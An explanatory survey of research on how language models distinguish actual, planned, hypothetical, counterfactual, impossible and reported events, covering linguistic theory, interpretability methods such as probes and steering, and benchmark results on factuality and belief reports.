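# How language models represent actual, planned, hypothetical and counterfactual events

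## Actual, planned, hypothetical and counterfactual events

Language lets people describe events beyond the here and now, including events that never happen. Linguists call this displacement. *Modality and Language*, an encyclopedia entry, treats two parts of meaning as central to it: tense and related categories, which place a description in time, and modality, which places it among possibilities. A news report, a plan, a forecast and a novel can mention the same event in nearly the same words, and the reader has to work out whether it happened. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, must do the same when they summarise a document, answer questions about it or act on it. They learn by predicting text that mixes facts with plans, suppositions, errors and fiction, mostly without labels.

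### One bridge, several statuses

Suppose that someone reads this in June, from a writer with no reason to mislead:

> In March the council planned to close the bridge on 1 May. On 20 April it cancelled the closure. If the bridge had closed, buses would have used Dock Road. The mayor believes the bridge closed.

| Sentence | The reader may conclude | The reader may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The council planned to close the bridge. | In March there was a plan, with a date. | The bridge closed on 1 May. |
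| It cancelled the closure. | The plan existed, and lapsed on 20 April. | There was never a plan. Nor is it certain that the bridge stayed open, since a flood could have shut it anyway. |
| Had the bridge closed, buses would have used Dock Road. | A closure would have sent buses that way, and the writer probably thinks there was none. | Buses used Dock Road. Nor does it follow that no bus did. |
| The mayor believes that it closed. | The mayor would probably answer "yes" if someone asked. | The bridge closed. |

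The opening sentence is still true after the cancellation, because the council did plan a closure. A reader who now denies that is as mistaken as one who expects roadworks.

An *actual* event is one that happened. A *planned* event is one that somebody intends to bring about, and it becomes *cancelled* when somebody with the power to do so withdraws the plan. A *hypothetical* is a supposition that leaves open whether it is true ("if the bridge closed, buses used Dock Road"). A *counterfactual* is a supposition presented as contrary to fact ("had the bridge closed"). A *believed* or *reported* event is real according to somebody whom the writer mentions and may disagree with, and a *fictional* event is real within a story. *Unreal Patterns* (Beverley, Logan and Smith, 2025) separates some of these by what the information does. Fiction describes, a blueprint or a bill prescribes how somebody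 wants the world to be, and a simulation represents how a system might behave. A prescription may never take effect, and the paper gives the example of the Child Labor Amendment to the US Constitution, which too few states ratified.

The grammatical signals of an event's status are small and easy to lose. *Modality and Negation in Event Extraction* (Bijl de Vroe, Guillou and colleagues, 2021) varies the clause "protesters attacked the police" so that protesters "may have attacked", "did not attack" or "refrained from attacking", or so that the clause becomes "if protesters attack", "had protesters attacked" or "journalists said that protesters attacked". None of these variants entails an attack, but a program that kept only the nouns and the main verb would record one in every case.

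### Modality, factuality, plausibility and truth

*Modality* is the part of meaning that presents something as possible, necessary, desired, permitted or planned rather than as actual. *The Possible, the Plausible, and the Desirable* (Pyatkin, Sadde and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a conference paper that a group aims to, wants to, ought to or is likely to present. Checking the conference proceedings would not verify any of these four claims.

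*Event factuality* is how far a text commits its writer, or a source the writer quotes, to an event having happened. Saurí and Pustejovsky (2012), in *Are You Sure That This Happened?*, stress that this concerns how an informant presents the event, which may not match what happened or even what the informant believes. They therefore assign a separate value, on a scale of certainty, for each source at each moment. In the bridge text, the closure can be rated "happened" for the mayor and close to "did not happen" for the writer without contradiction. The choice of verb can affect whether the writer is committed. "The mayor knew that the bridge had closed" commits both the writer and the mayor, while "the mayor said that the bridge had closed" leaves the writer uncommitted.

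*Plausibility* here means whether the event could happen given how the world works, regardless of what any text claims. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) uses the term "modal categories" for grades of plausibility, from probable to inconceivable. *Truth* means whether the claim is correct.

Suppose the bridge did in fact stay open, except in the opening pair of sentences. Each pair of notions then comes apart:

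- Modality and factuality: "The council was able to close the bridge" and "The council closed the bridge" both imply a closure, but only "was able to" adds a remark about ability.
- Modality and plausibility: "The council plans to move the bridge to the Moon by Friday" presents an impossible event as planned.
- Modality and truth: "The council planned to close the bridge" is true, though no closure followed.
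- Factuality and plausibility: "The bridge turned to glass overnight" commits its writer to something that cannot happen.
- Factuality and truth: "The bridge certainly closed on 1 May" carries full commitment and is false.
- Plausibility and truth: "The council cancelled the closure on 19 April" describes a perfectly ordinary event and has the wrong date.

Modality and factuality seem too closely related to be "completely orthogonal", as Pyatkin and colleagues call them. Saurí and Pustejovsky define factuality in terms of polarity (did or did not) and certainty, and certainty is itself a modal notion: "may have closed" commits the writer to less than "closed" because of its modal verb. The sentence pair that Pyatkin and colleagues offer is also awkward support for their claim. They take "The WSJ announced that she reached the shore" to imply that she reached it, but on Saurí and Pustejovsky's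 account, at least a plain verb of saying would leave the writer uncommitted. It is safer to say that neither notion determines the other. Factuality is about whether the text presents the event as having happened, and modality is often the reason it does not.

### Possible worlds

Semanticists analyse modal verbs and conditionals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. *Modality and Language* summarises the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account, in which "the bridge might be closed" is true if the bridge is closed in at least one accessible world, and "the bridge must be closed" is true if it is closed in all of them. The kind of modality determines which worlds are accessible. When the sentence expresses a guess, they are the worlds compatible with the evidence.

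An account of obligations also needs a way to rank possible worlds. Suppose that a city forbids double parking and fines those who do it, and that Robin has double-parked. "Robin must pay a fine" is true, even though nobody double-parks or pays the fine in worlds where everyone obeys the bylaws. Kratzer therefore starts from worlds that share the relevant facts, including Robin's offence, and ranks them by how well they fit the bylaws. The sentence is true because Robin pays in the highest-ranked of these worlds.

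The most popular analysis of counterfactuals among philosophers goes back to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives a simplified version, in which "if A were the case, C would be" is true when C holds in all the closest accessible worlds where A holds. Lewis measured closeness by similarity to the actual world. To judge the sentence about Dock Road, one imagines a world where the bridge closes and as little else as possible changes, so buses still run and Dock Road is still there. Adding a detail to the condition can change whether the sentence is true. If the bridge had closed *and Dock Road had flooded*, buses would have gone some other way.

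The difficulty is deciding what counts as "as little else as possible". If we suppose the bridge was closed, we must also drop the traffic that crossed it that day, but nobody has found an uncontroversial rule for which facts to keep. The choice depends partly on context. Had Caesar commanded in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his ruthlessness, or catapults if it is about his weapons.

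The counterfactual form also doesn't prove that the supposition is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is ill. If he had swallowed arsenic, he would have had exactly the symptoms he has now, and a doctor could say so as evidence *for* arsenic. The sentence about Dock Road therefore only suggests, on its own, that the bridge stayed open. The hypothetical and counterfactual forms differ once the supposition has been ruled out. After "The bridge never closed", it sounds wrong to add "If it closed, buses used Dock Road", but "Had it closed, buses would have used Dock Road" sounds fine.

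### What it means for a model to track a status

The claim that a language model tracks whether the bridge closed can mean that its answers are right, that a researcher can read the information from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text), or that the model uses that information to produce its answers.

These claims need different evidence. A model could answer "no" to "Did the bridge close?" merely because the word "cancelled" appears nearby, and it would then fail on "The council cancelled its meeting and closed the bridge." Activations can also contain information that doesn't affect the output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) states that "encoding does not directly imply use", and *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) starts from the same warning.

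Philosophers have tried to define when such information counts as a representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for linguistic properties. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding ties use to a particular task, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes the account less general. For event status, the tie to a task seems to be an advantage, because a model might use the cancellation when asked about it directly but ignore it when drafting a travel notice. A single verdict covering both tasks would hide that failure.

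### Reading and changing activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write its update at layer *l* as two additions:

x_mid = x_l + attention(x_l)

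x_(l+1) = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. In a simplified example with two entries instead of the thousands in a real vector, the vector for "closure" starts as (1, 0). Attention adds (0, 2) and the feed-forward block adds (0, 1), giving (1, 3). In these models, attention uses only the current token and earlier ones. The vectors for "close the bridge" in the council's original plan therefore cannot contain information about the later cancellation, and a researcher has to look for it at the word "cancelled" or afterwards.

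A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations without changing the model. Given sentences labelled "happened" or "cancelled", training finds a weight for each entry of the activation vector. With weights (1, −1), the activation (5, 1) scores 4 and (1, 3) scores −2, so a cut-off at zero separates them. If every "cancelled" sentence in the training set contains the word "not", the probe may detect only that word rather than whether the event happened.

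A *difference vector* is the average activation for one kind of input minus the average for another, so computing it doesn't require training a classifier. For example, if two "happened" sentences give (4, 1) and (6, 1), their average is (5, 1). If two "cancelled" sentences give (1, 2) and (1, 4), their average is (1, 3), and the difference vector is (4, −2). To score a new activation, we multiply each of its entries by the matching entry of the difference vector and add the results, so (4, 2) scores 16 − 4 = 12. This is higher than 8, the score of the point halfway between the averages, so the new sentence falls on the "happened" side. Researchers call a direction that separates true statements from false ones a truth direction.

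*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well such scores separate two groups. It is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. If two "happened" sentences score 12 and 5, and two "cancelled" ones score 7 and −2, the "happened" sentence scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have an excellent AUROC and still misclassify most sentences if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

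Probes, difference vectors and AUROC all concern what a researcher can read from a model, and finding out what the model uses requires an intervention. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". For the bridge, the two prompts could be "The council confirmed the closure. On 1 May the bridge was" and the same text with "cancelled" in place of "confirmed". If copying the vector at "closure" from the "cancelled" run into the "confirmed" run moves the answer from "closed" towards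 "open", that vector carries something the model uses.

Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is *necessary*. Suppose the answer "open" depends on two components together, one that registers the cancellation and one that registers which bridge the text is about. Restoring either alone changes nothing, but disrupting either breaks the answer, so a researcher who ran only the sufficiency test would miss both. Patching also traces only the effects of differences between the two prompts, and "confirmed" and "cancelled" differ in more than what happens to the bridge. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) adds that a patch alone does not show whether an activation carries the information itself or only passes on an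 intermediate signal.

*Steering* adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, usually a difference vector multiplied by a chosen strength. Adding (4, −2) at strength 1 to the "cancelled" average (1, 3) gives (5, 1), the "happened" average. If the model then answers that the bridge closed, steering along this direction can change its answers. It might do so by changing what the model computes about the bridge, or by making "yes" more likely whatever the question. Asking whether the bridge stayed open helps to distinguish these explanations, because the answer should become "no" if steering changed the status of the closure.

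## Telling possible events from impossible ones

A reader can reject some reports without checking any records. Whether the council closed its bridge is a question about that council and that day, but general knowledge is enough to reject a report that the bridge turned to glass. To find out whether language models have this kind of knowledge, researchers test whether they separate *modal categories*, classes of event description that differ in whether the event could occur. *Is This Just Fantasy?*, which Michael Lepori and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, illustrates four of them with ways to chill a drink:

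- *Probable*: with ice. This is possible and commonplace.
- *Improbable*: with snow. This is possible but unusual.
- *Impossible*: with fire. This breaks a law of nature, though it might work in a world with different laws.
- *Inconceivable*: with "yesterday". Different laws of nature would not help, because a day is not the kind of thing that anyone can use on a drink.

The last example violates what linguists call a *selectional restriction*, a requirement that a verb places on the words that go with it. "The laptop bought the teacher" violates another, since a buyer has to be animate.

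These boundaries follow everyday intuition more closely than physics. For example, a gas refrigerator does chill drinks with a flame. Studies also use the labels differently. The two earlier studies described below count "The laptop bought the teacher" as impossible, while Lepori and colleagues count it as inconceivable.

### Sentence probability as a test

A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. In practice researchers add logarithms, which gives the same ranking:

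log P(sentence) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The test uses *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible. A model is correct when it gives the higher probability to the sentence describing the possible event, so guessing would score 50%. The test needs no instructions, so it works on base models, which have been trained only to predict text.

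Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), on pairs of sentences in which one event was likelier than the other. Many pairs swapped the participants, so both sentences contained the same words. When one event was impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models chose the possible event 93% to 98% of the time. When the second event was unlikely but possible, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they chose the likelier one 74% to 84% of the time. Average human ratings were higher for the likelier event in 95% of those pairs.

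The models scored well on the laptop pairs, but their scores also depended on wording. Kauf and colleagues compared sentences that meant nearly the same thing, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer". People's plausibility ratings for the two wordings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while the correlation for the models' scores was between 0.27 and 0.56. Word frequency and sentence length affected the models' scores but not people's ratings. Training text may also distort the scores, because people write about remarkable events more readily than routine ones.

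Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, varying how typical an event was and how closely its last word related to the rest of the sentence. For example, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" could end with "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". Only the first three can discover anything, but "medication" fits the topic better than "guest". The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among dozens of base models on English pairs of each type.

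| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 95.5–100% |
| doctor | medication | 85.8–98.1% |
| patient | stamp | 87.1–98.7% |
| patient | medication | 69.0–79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 68.4–84.5% |
| guest | medication | 16.8–42.6% |

The scores in the last row are too far below 50% to be the result of guessing. Some cue led the models to prefer the wrong sentence, probably its relatedness to the topic. On Mandarin pairs of the same type, the models scored 22% to 50%. Larger models did no better, and Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), had the lowest English score. Michaelov and colleagues also tracked the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through their training. Accuracy on the other comparisons generally rose, but accuracy on the guest–medication type never rose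 above chance.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models may rely on typicality and relatedness "rather than actual world knowledge". That seems right for the models' predictions, but a model could fail the test while its activations contain good information about which event is possible. The two sentences in a pair are identical up to the last word, so the test mostly measures whether the model assigns a higher probability to "guest" or "medication" as the next word in a text about a cure, and a good predictor of text should favour words that fit the topic.

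### Modal difference vectors

Lepori and colleagues looked for that information directly. Kauf and colleagues had already trained linear probes to separate plausible from implausible sentences, but a probe trained on pairs like the laptop one did worse on pairs like the nanny one. Lepori and colleagues cover more categories and use difference vectors instead of trained probes.

The vectors come from sentences that Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman wrote for an earlier study of people and models. In one item, baking a cake is impossible "inside a freezer" and inconceivable "inside a sigh". Hu, Sosa and Ullman estimated that sentences from all four categories turn up about equally often in ordinary text, so a model should not be able to sort them by frequency alone.

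Take the contrast between probable and impossible, with the pair "Someone built a bridge out of steel" and "Someone built a bridge out of soup". The researchers run the model on each sentence and save the activation at the final full stop, the only token whose vector can draw on the entire sentence. They subtract the second activation from the first, do the same for every other pair, and average the results. If rᵢ⁺ and rᵢ⁻ are the activations for the probable and impossible sentences in pair *i*, the *modal difference vector* for *n* pairs is

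v̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ⁺ − rᵢ⁻)

To classify a new pair, such as chilling a drink with ice and with fire, they project both activations onto this vector and compare the results. The classification is correct if

r⁺ · v̄ > r⁻ · v̄

where the dot stands for the usual multiply-and-add score. Like the probability test, this rule only ranks two sentences against each other. It has no cut-off that would mark a single sentence as impossible.

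Four categories give six contrasts, each with its own vector and layer. The researchers chose each layer by *five-fold cross-validation*. They divided the pairs into five groups, computed a vector from four of them, measured its accuracy on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. They picked the layer with the highest accuracy, or the median of the tied layers if there was a tie, and then recomputed the vector from all the pairs.

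### How well the vectors classify

The study covers eleven models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of OLMo 2 and two of Gemma 2. The largest has 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To test whether the vectors worked beyond one set of sentences, the researchers tried them on three others. One included biological impossibilities, such as a person born with wings. Another contained Kauf and colleagues' swapped sentences, and the third was the English set used for the guest–medication result.

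The study compared the modal difference vectors with sentence probability, randomly chosen directions, and *principal components*, the directions along which a model's activations vary most, here on Wikipedia text. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every contrast in the new sets, which had no pairs contrasting impossible with inconceivable events. Brown University's news release about the study, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, reports roughly 85% accuracy in distinguishing improbable from impossible events, one of the hardest contrasts.

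The most telling results come from pairs designed to mislead, such as "The scientific research was funded by the" followed by either "traveler" or "microscope". Sentence probability systematically favoured the wrong ending, here "microscope", while the modal difference vectors and the principal components did well. On the swapped sentences, the modal difference vectors and sentence probability did best. Only the modal difference vectors were reliable on both kinds of pair. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about plausibility that sentence probability obscures.

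Models below 2 billion parameters did clearly worse on the new sets. Sentence probability even separated probable from inconceivable events better than the vectors did. This may be because no single direction in these models covers both abstract nouns in the wrong place ("inside a sigh") and inanimate buyers. The figure of 2 billion deserves some caution because four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, so the comparison is partly between older and newer models.

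### The order in which distinctions appear

Lepori and colleagues also used only Hu, Sosa and Ullman's sentences to measure the order in which models come to distinguish the categories. Models first separated inconceivable events from all the others, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The order was broadly the same whether they compared smaller models with larger ones, early layers with later ones, or saved versions of OLMo 2 7B from early and late in its training.

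Models may learn to recognize inconceivable sentences first because these combine words that rarely appear together in text, such as a cake being inside a sigh. The contrast they learn last, between improbable and impossible events, is also hard for young children. The parallel is suggestive, but almost any learner might well find a coarse distinction easier than a fine one.

### Agreement with human judgements

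People sometimes disagree about which category an event belongs to. To test whether the vectors reflect this disagreement, the researchers described each sentence by three numbers, its projections onto the probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable vectors. From these numbers, a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, predicted what share of people would choose each category. The prediction for each sentence came from a regression fitted to all the others.

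The examples below come from Gemma 2 9B. Here people chose only between "possible" and "impossible", and the numbers are the predicted and actual shares who chose "possible".

| Someone is about to… | People | Prediction from vectors | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
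| stay awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vectors place five days without sleep between the clear cases of five hours and five years, much as people do, whereas sentence probability barely distinguishes five hours from five years. Across three sets of human judgements, the vectors generally gave better predictions than all the rival methods. Sentence probability was at a disadvantage because it supplies one number per sentence and the vectors supply three, but the principal components and random directions also supplied three. The regression was fitted to people's answers, so the result shows that the projections contain the information needed to predict human disagreement, but not that the model itself would give divided answers.

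It is less clear what the individual vectors track. Projections onto the probable–improbable vector correlated closely with people's ratings of how likely an event was, while those onto the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated with how easy a sentence was to picture. The improbable–impossible vector correlated with a wider mix of properties, including likelihood, ease of imagining, grammaticality and whether the sentence made sense, so it may partly reflect general oddness. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) raises a similar doubt about its own experiment. Before the model gave an explicit classification, its residual stream already contained information about whether language was coherent, but this could be a shared signal for violated expectations rather than a representation of impossibility.

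### Steering towards the impossible

The evidence so far concerns what researchers can read from the activations. As a first test of whether the vectors affect output, Lepori and colleagues wrote 30 sentence openings for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B to complete. They steered the models by adding a modal difference vector, multiplied by five, at every token. Without steering, Gemma continued "Someone fed the child with a" with phrases such as "spoon" and "bottle of milk". Steering towards the impossible produced "new song" and "video game", and steering towards the inconceivable produced "smile" and "team". Some attempts failed. For example, Llama still wrote that someone hit the ball with a "bat" when steered towards the inconceivable.

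The researchers measured how unexpected each continuation was to the unsteered model. As predicted, continuations were least unexpected without steering, and increasingly unexpected with the improbable, impossible and inconceivable vectors. But a large enough push in almost any direction can make a model's output strange, and the researchers compared steering only with no steering, not with a random vector of the same size. The three vectors may also differ in length, in which case multiplying each by five would steer the model more strongly with some than with others. The examples are more persuasive than this measurement, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

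### Plausible events that never happened

Impossible events never happen, but a possible event may not have happened either. "The council closed the bridge" describes an ordinary event even if the council cancelled the closure and the bridge stayed open. Given that sentence alone, a model computes the same activations whether the sentence is true or false, so their projection onto any vector is also the same. Mentioning the cancellation would change the activations, but "The council cancelled the closure" describes an equally ordinary event. If a direction separates sentences about steel bridges from sentences about bridges made of soup, there is no reason to expect it to also separate bridges that closed from bridges that stayed open.

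## Whether a text says that an event happened

Closing a bridge is an ordinary thing for a council to do, so a reader has to judge whether it happened from how the writer presents it. Linguists have built large collections of text in which people label each event by whether the text says it happened, and researchers use these labels to score language models.

### The factuality scale

The usual labels for polarity and certainty go back to FactBank, a collection of news articles that Saurí and Pustejovsky annotated in 2009. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-FACT*, use five values:

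| Value | The text presents the event as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CT+ | certainly having happened | The council closed the bridge. |
| PS+ | possibly having happened | The council may have closed the bridge. |
| PS− | possibly not having happened | The council may not have closed the bridge. |
| CT− | certainly not having happened | The council did not close the bridge. |
| Uu | undetermined | The mayor asked whether the council had closed the bridge. |

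"May have closed" and "may not have closed" can both be true, so the labels PS+ and PS− record whether the writer leans towards thinking the event happened or thinking it didn't. Some other collections use a number from −3 to 3 instead.

Because each source gets its own value, a complete annotation is a list of triples. Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, give the example "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", which yields:

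(writer, said, CT+), (writer, phasing, Uu), (Trurit, phasing, CT+)

The Uu label is strict, because most readers would probably believe the company. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) summarises an experiment by Ross and Pavlick with 137 verbs, in which both people and the language model BERT tended to infer that the reported claim was true. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) describes an extension of FactBank that records whether the annotators themselves believed that the event had happened or would happen. A model that answers "yes" to "Is Trurit phasing out its routers?" may therefore be wrong by FactBank's rules but still agree with most people.

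### Wording that changes the value

Negating the main verb shows how differently verbs treat the event that follows them.

| Sentence | Did the bridge close? | Same sentence, negated | Did the bridge close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor knows that the bridge closed. | Yes | The mayor does not know that the bridge closed. | Yes |
| The mayor believes that the bridge closed. | Open | The mayor does not believe that the bridge closed. | Open |
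| The council managed to close the bridge. | Yes | The council did not manage to close the bridge. | No |
| The council failed to close the bridge. | No | The council did not fail to close the bridge. | Yes |

"Know", "realise" and "regret" are *factive* verbs. They present what follows as true, even in a negated sentence or a question ("Does the mayor know that the bridge closed?"). "Believe", "think" and "say" are *non-factive*. They leave open whether what follows is true, although they can still suggest an answer. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that "thinks" makes both people and models more likely to conclude that the belief is false.

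*Implicative* verbs such as "manage" and "fail" imply either that an event happened or that it didn't, and negation reverses the implication. A program that only looked for "not" would get "did not fail to close" wrong. One that looked up each verb in a list would have trouble with "forget", because the implication depends on the words that follow. "The council forgot to close the bridge" implies that it stayed open, while "The council forgot that it had closed the bridge" implies that it closed. "Tried to close", like other descriptions of unfinished actions, doesn't imply either outcome.

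Modal verbs are harder to place on the scale because their strength depends on what follows. Bijl de Vroe and colleagues compiled a lexicon of 530 words and phrases and graded many of them from 4 (definitely) to 0 (definitely not). "Succeed" gets 4, "conceivably" 2 and "impossible" 0. But the researchers point out that "could win the lottery" deserves a different grade from "could have breakfast". Cues can also combine, as in "might not play", which their program treats as uncertain rather than negated because the game may still take place.

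### How models score on annotated text

Li and colleagues' collection contains 112,276 events from 4,480 documents. GPT-3.5 labelled some of the training events as having clearly happened, and human annotators labelled all the other events, using only the text. When two groups labelled the same 100 documents, they agreed 96.1% of the time.

About 94% of the events are CT+, so a program that gave every event this value would usually be right, but it would miss every denial. Li and colleagues therefore report *F1*, which combines precision (the share of events given a value that actually have it) with recall (the share of events with a value that are given it). They calculate F1 for each of the five values and average the results. The program that always answers CT+ would average roughly 19%, because it would score about 97% on CT+ and zero on the other four values.

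DMBERT, a version of BERT trained on the labelled events, scored highest, at 47.6%. GPT-4, given only five examples in its prompt, scored 40.2%, or 42.8% if it reasoned step by step first. GPT-3.5 scored 17.9%, slightly worse than always answering "happened". Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 found only 39% of the events that the text presented as certainly not having happened. Its F1 was 94.5% on CT+, 49.8% on PS+ and 42.6% on CT−. Its scores on PS− and Uu were lower still, though the sample of 2,000 events used for GPT-4 probably contained fewer than 20 PS− events, too few for a reliable score.

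The models also had trouble pointing to the words, such as "may", that determine a value. In 37.6% of its errors on that task, GPT-4 gave the right value but pointed to the wrong words. It may have reached the value in some other way, or it may be bad at explaining its answers.

Li and colleagues then tested whether factuality labels help models answer questions about a document. They wrote 450 yes-or-no questions, each based on an event that the text did not present as certain. Adding the correct labels to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 83.3% to 97.8%, and labels predicted by a small trained model raised it to 94.4%. These gains may overstate the benefit, because a label such as "possibly did not happen" strongly hints that the answer is "no". At least one of the official answers is also doubtful. The question is whether a bus bombing happened because the bus company refused to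 pay protection money, and the official answer is "no". The document leaves this open, since it reports claims that the company had received threats for refusing to pay, but also reports that the militants deny involvement.

*Zero-Shot Belief* covers quoted sources as well as the writer. Murzaku and Rambow asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, for complete triples from 280 FactBank sentences. The models did better when a separate trained program marked the events first. With this help, R1 reached an F1 of 72.0%, above the previous record of 69.5% set by a model trained for the task. o1 reached 78.9% on the writer's values alone, but no model scored above 25.3% on the values of quoted sources.

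The scoring behind this last figure is strict, since a triple counts only if the source, the event and the value all match. A low score therefore doesn't mean that models can hardly tell who is committed to what. Murzaku and Rambow sorted R1's 326 errors on quoted sources. In 123 of them R1 had the wrong source, often the writer instead of the person quoted, and in 77 it missed an event. In at most 73, less than a quarter, it had the right source and event but the wrong value, meaning that it misjudged how certain the source was.

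Some of the wrong values are plain mistakes. R1 tended to label events like the purchase in "Mary offered to buy an apple" as certain or probable, but they should be Uu, because offers, like plans, may not be carried out. Other values count as wrong because of FactBank's conventions. In "Mary said it will happen", FactBank labels the event Uu even for Mary because it lies in the future, although most readers would say that Mary has committed herself to it happening.

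### Hearsay, authority and other wordings

GPT-4 and R1 are now old models. More recent studies have mostly asked the simpler question of whether the wording of a claim affects how much a model relies on it. Jhang gave models a short description of a situation and asked how likely another statement was, before and after adding one piece of information. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but they are weaker evidence of rain if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang introduced the new information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". "Learn" is factive and "say" is not, so the information should count for less after "Someone said that".

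Jhang tested 15 combinations of model and settings, and in all of them the estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. The "someone said" version reduced this movement in 13 of the 15, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. For OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, it fell from 25.3 points to 19.9. The share of gpt-6.1-sol's estimates that moved in the wrong direction also rose, from 9.2% to 11.7%, so the model did not simply trust hearsay a little less in every case. Jhang had no human estimates for comparison, so it is unclear whether gpt-6.1-sol's discount of about a fifth is the right size.

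Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 ways of expressing a false claim, such as that London is the capital of France, and checked whether models with 1 to 30 billion parameters then gave the false answer. "My brother believes", "might" and counterfactual wordings were among the least persuasive, which fits the factuality scale. Appeals to authority ("According to the World Factbook") were among the most persuasive, although "according to" doesn't commit the writer to the claim. This is sensible if the model is judging how reliable the source is, but it means that such a test measures trust as well as an understanding of commitment. Commands were persuasive too, but the examples Du and colleagues give, "Remember that…" and "Don't forget that…", both contain a factive verb, so it is hard to say whether the command or the verb made them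 persuasive.

### "Do I believe that?"

Belief reports allow a cleaner test, because the right answer does not depend on whether the belief is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. In one of its 13 tasks, a user states "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The options are "yes", "no" and "undeterminable", and the right answer is always "yes".

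GPT-4o got 98.2% of these questions right when X was true and 64.4% when X was false. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, the version of the study published in 2025, covers 24 models and reports that DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

The models may misread "believe", treating "I believe that X" as if it were only a claim about X. Or they may understand the sentence but correct the user's facts instead of answering the question. One result from the original study already favours the second explanation. The models averaged 54.4% on false beliefs in the first person but about 80.7% on false beliefs that the question attributed to somebody else. The verb is the same in both, so a general failure to understand "believe" would not produce such a difference, but a habit of correcting the user might.

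Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested the two explanations more directly. They put 500 true and 500 false statements into 18 expressions of belief or doubt, and gave all 18,000 questions to each of ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download). With "believe", accuracy was on average 28 points higher for true statements than for false ones. The gap was 50 points for "vaguely remember" and 49 for "am certain". With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

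Fact-checking would produce that reversal. Suppose a user doubts that the Holy Land was under Buddhist rule before the First Crusade. A model that checks the history will find that the doubt is justified and answer "yes", which happens to be correct. If the user doubts something true, the same check will lead the model to answer "no", which is wrong.

Nguyen and Salim also added instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table shows average accuracy on false statements.

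| Expression | No instruction | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

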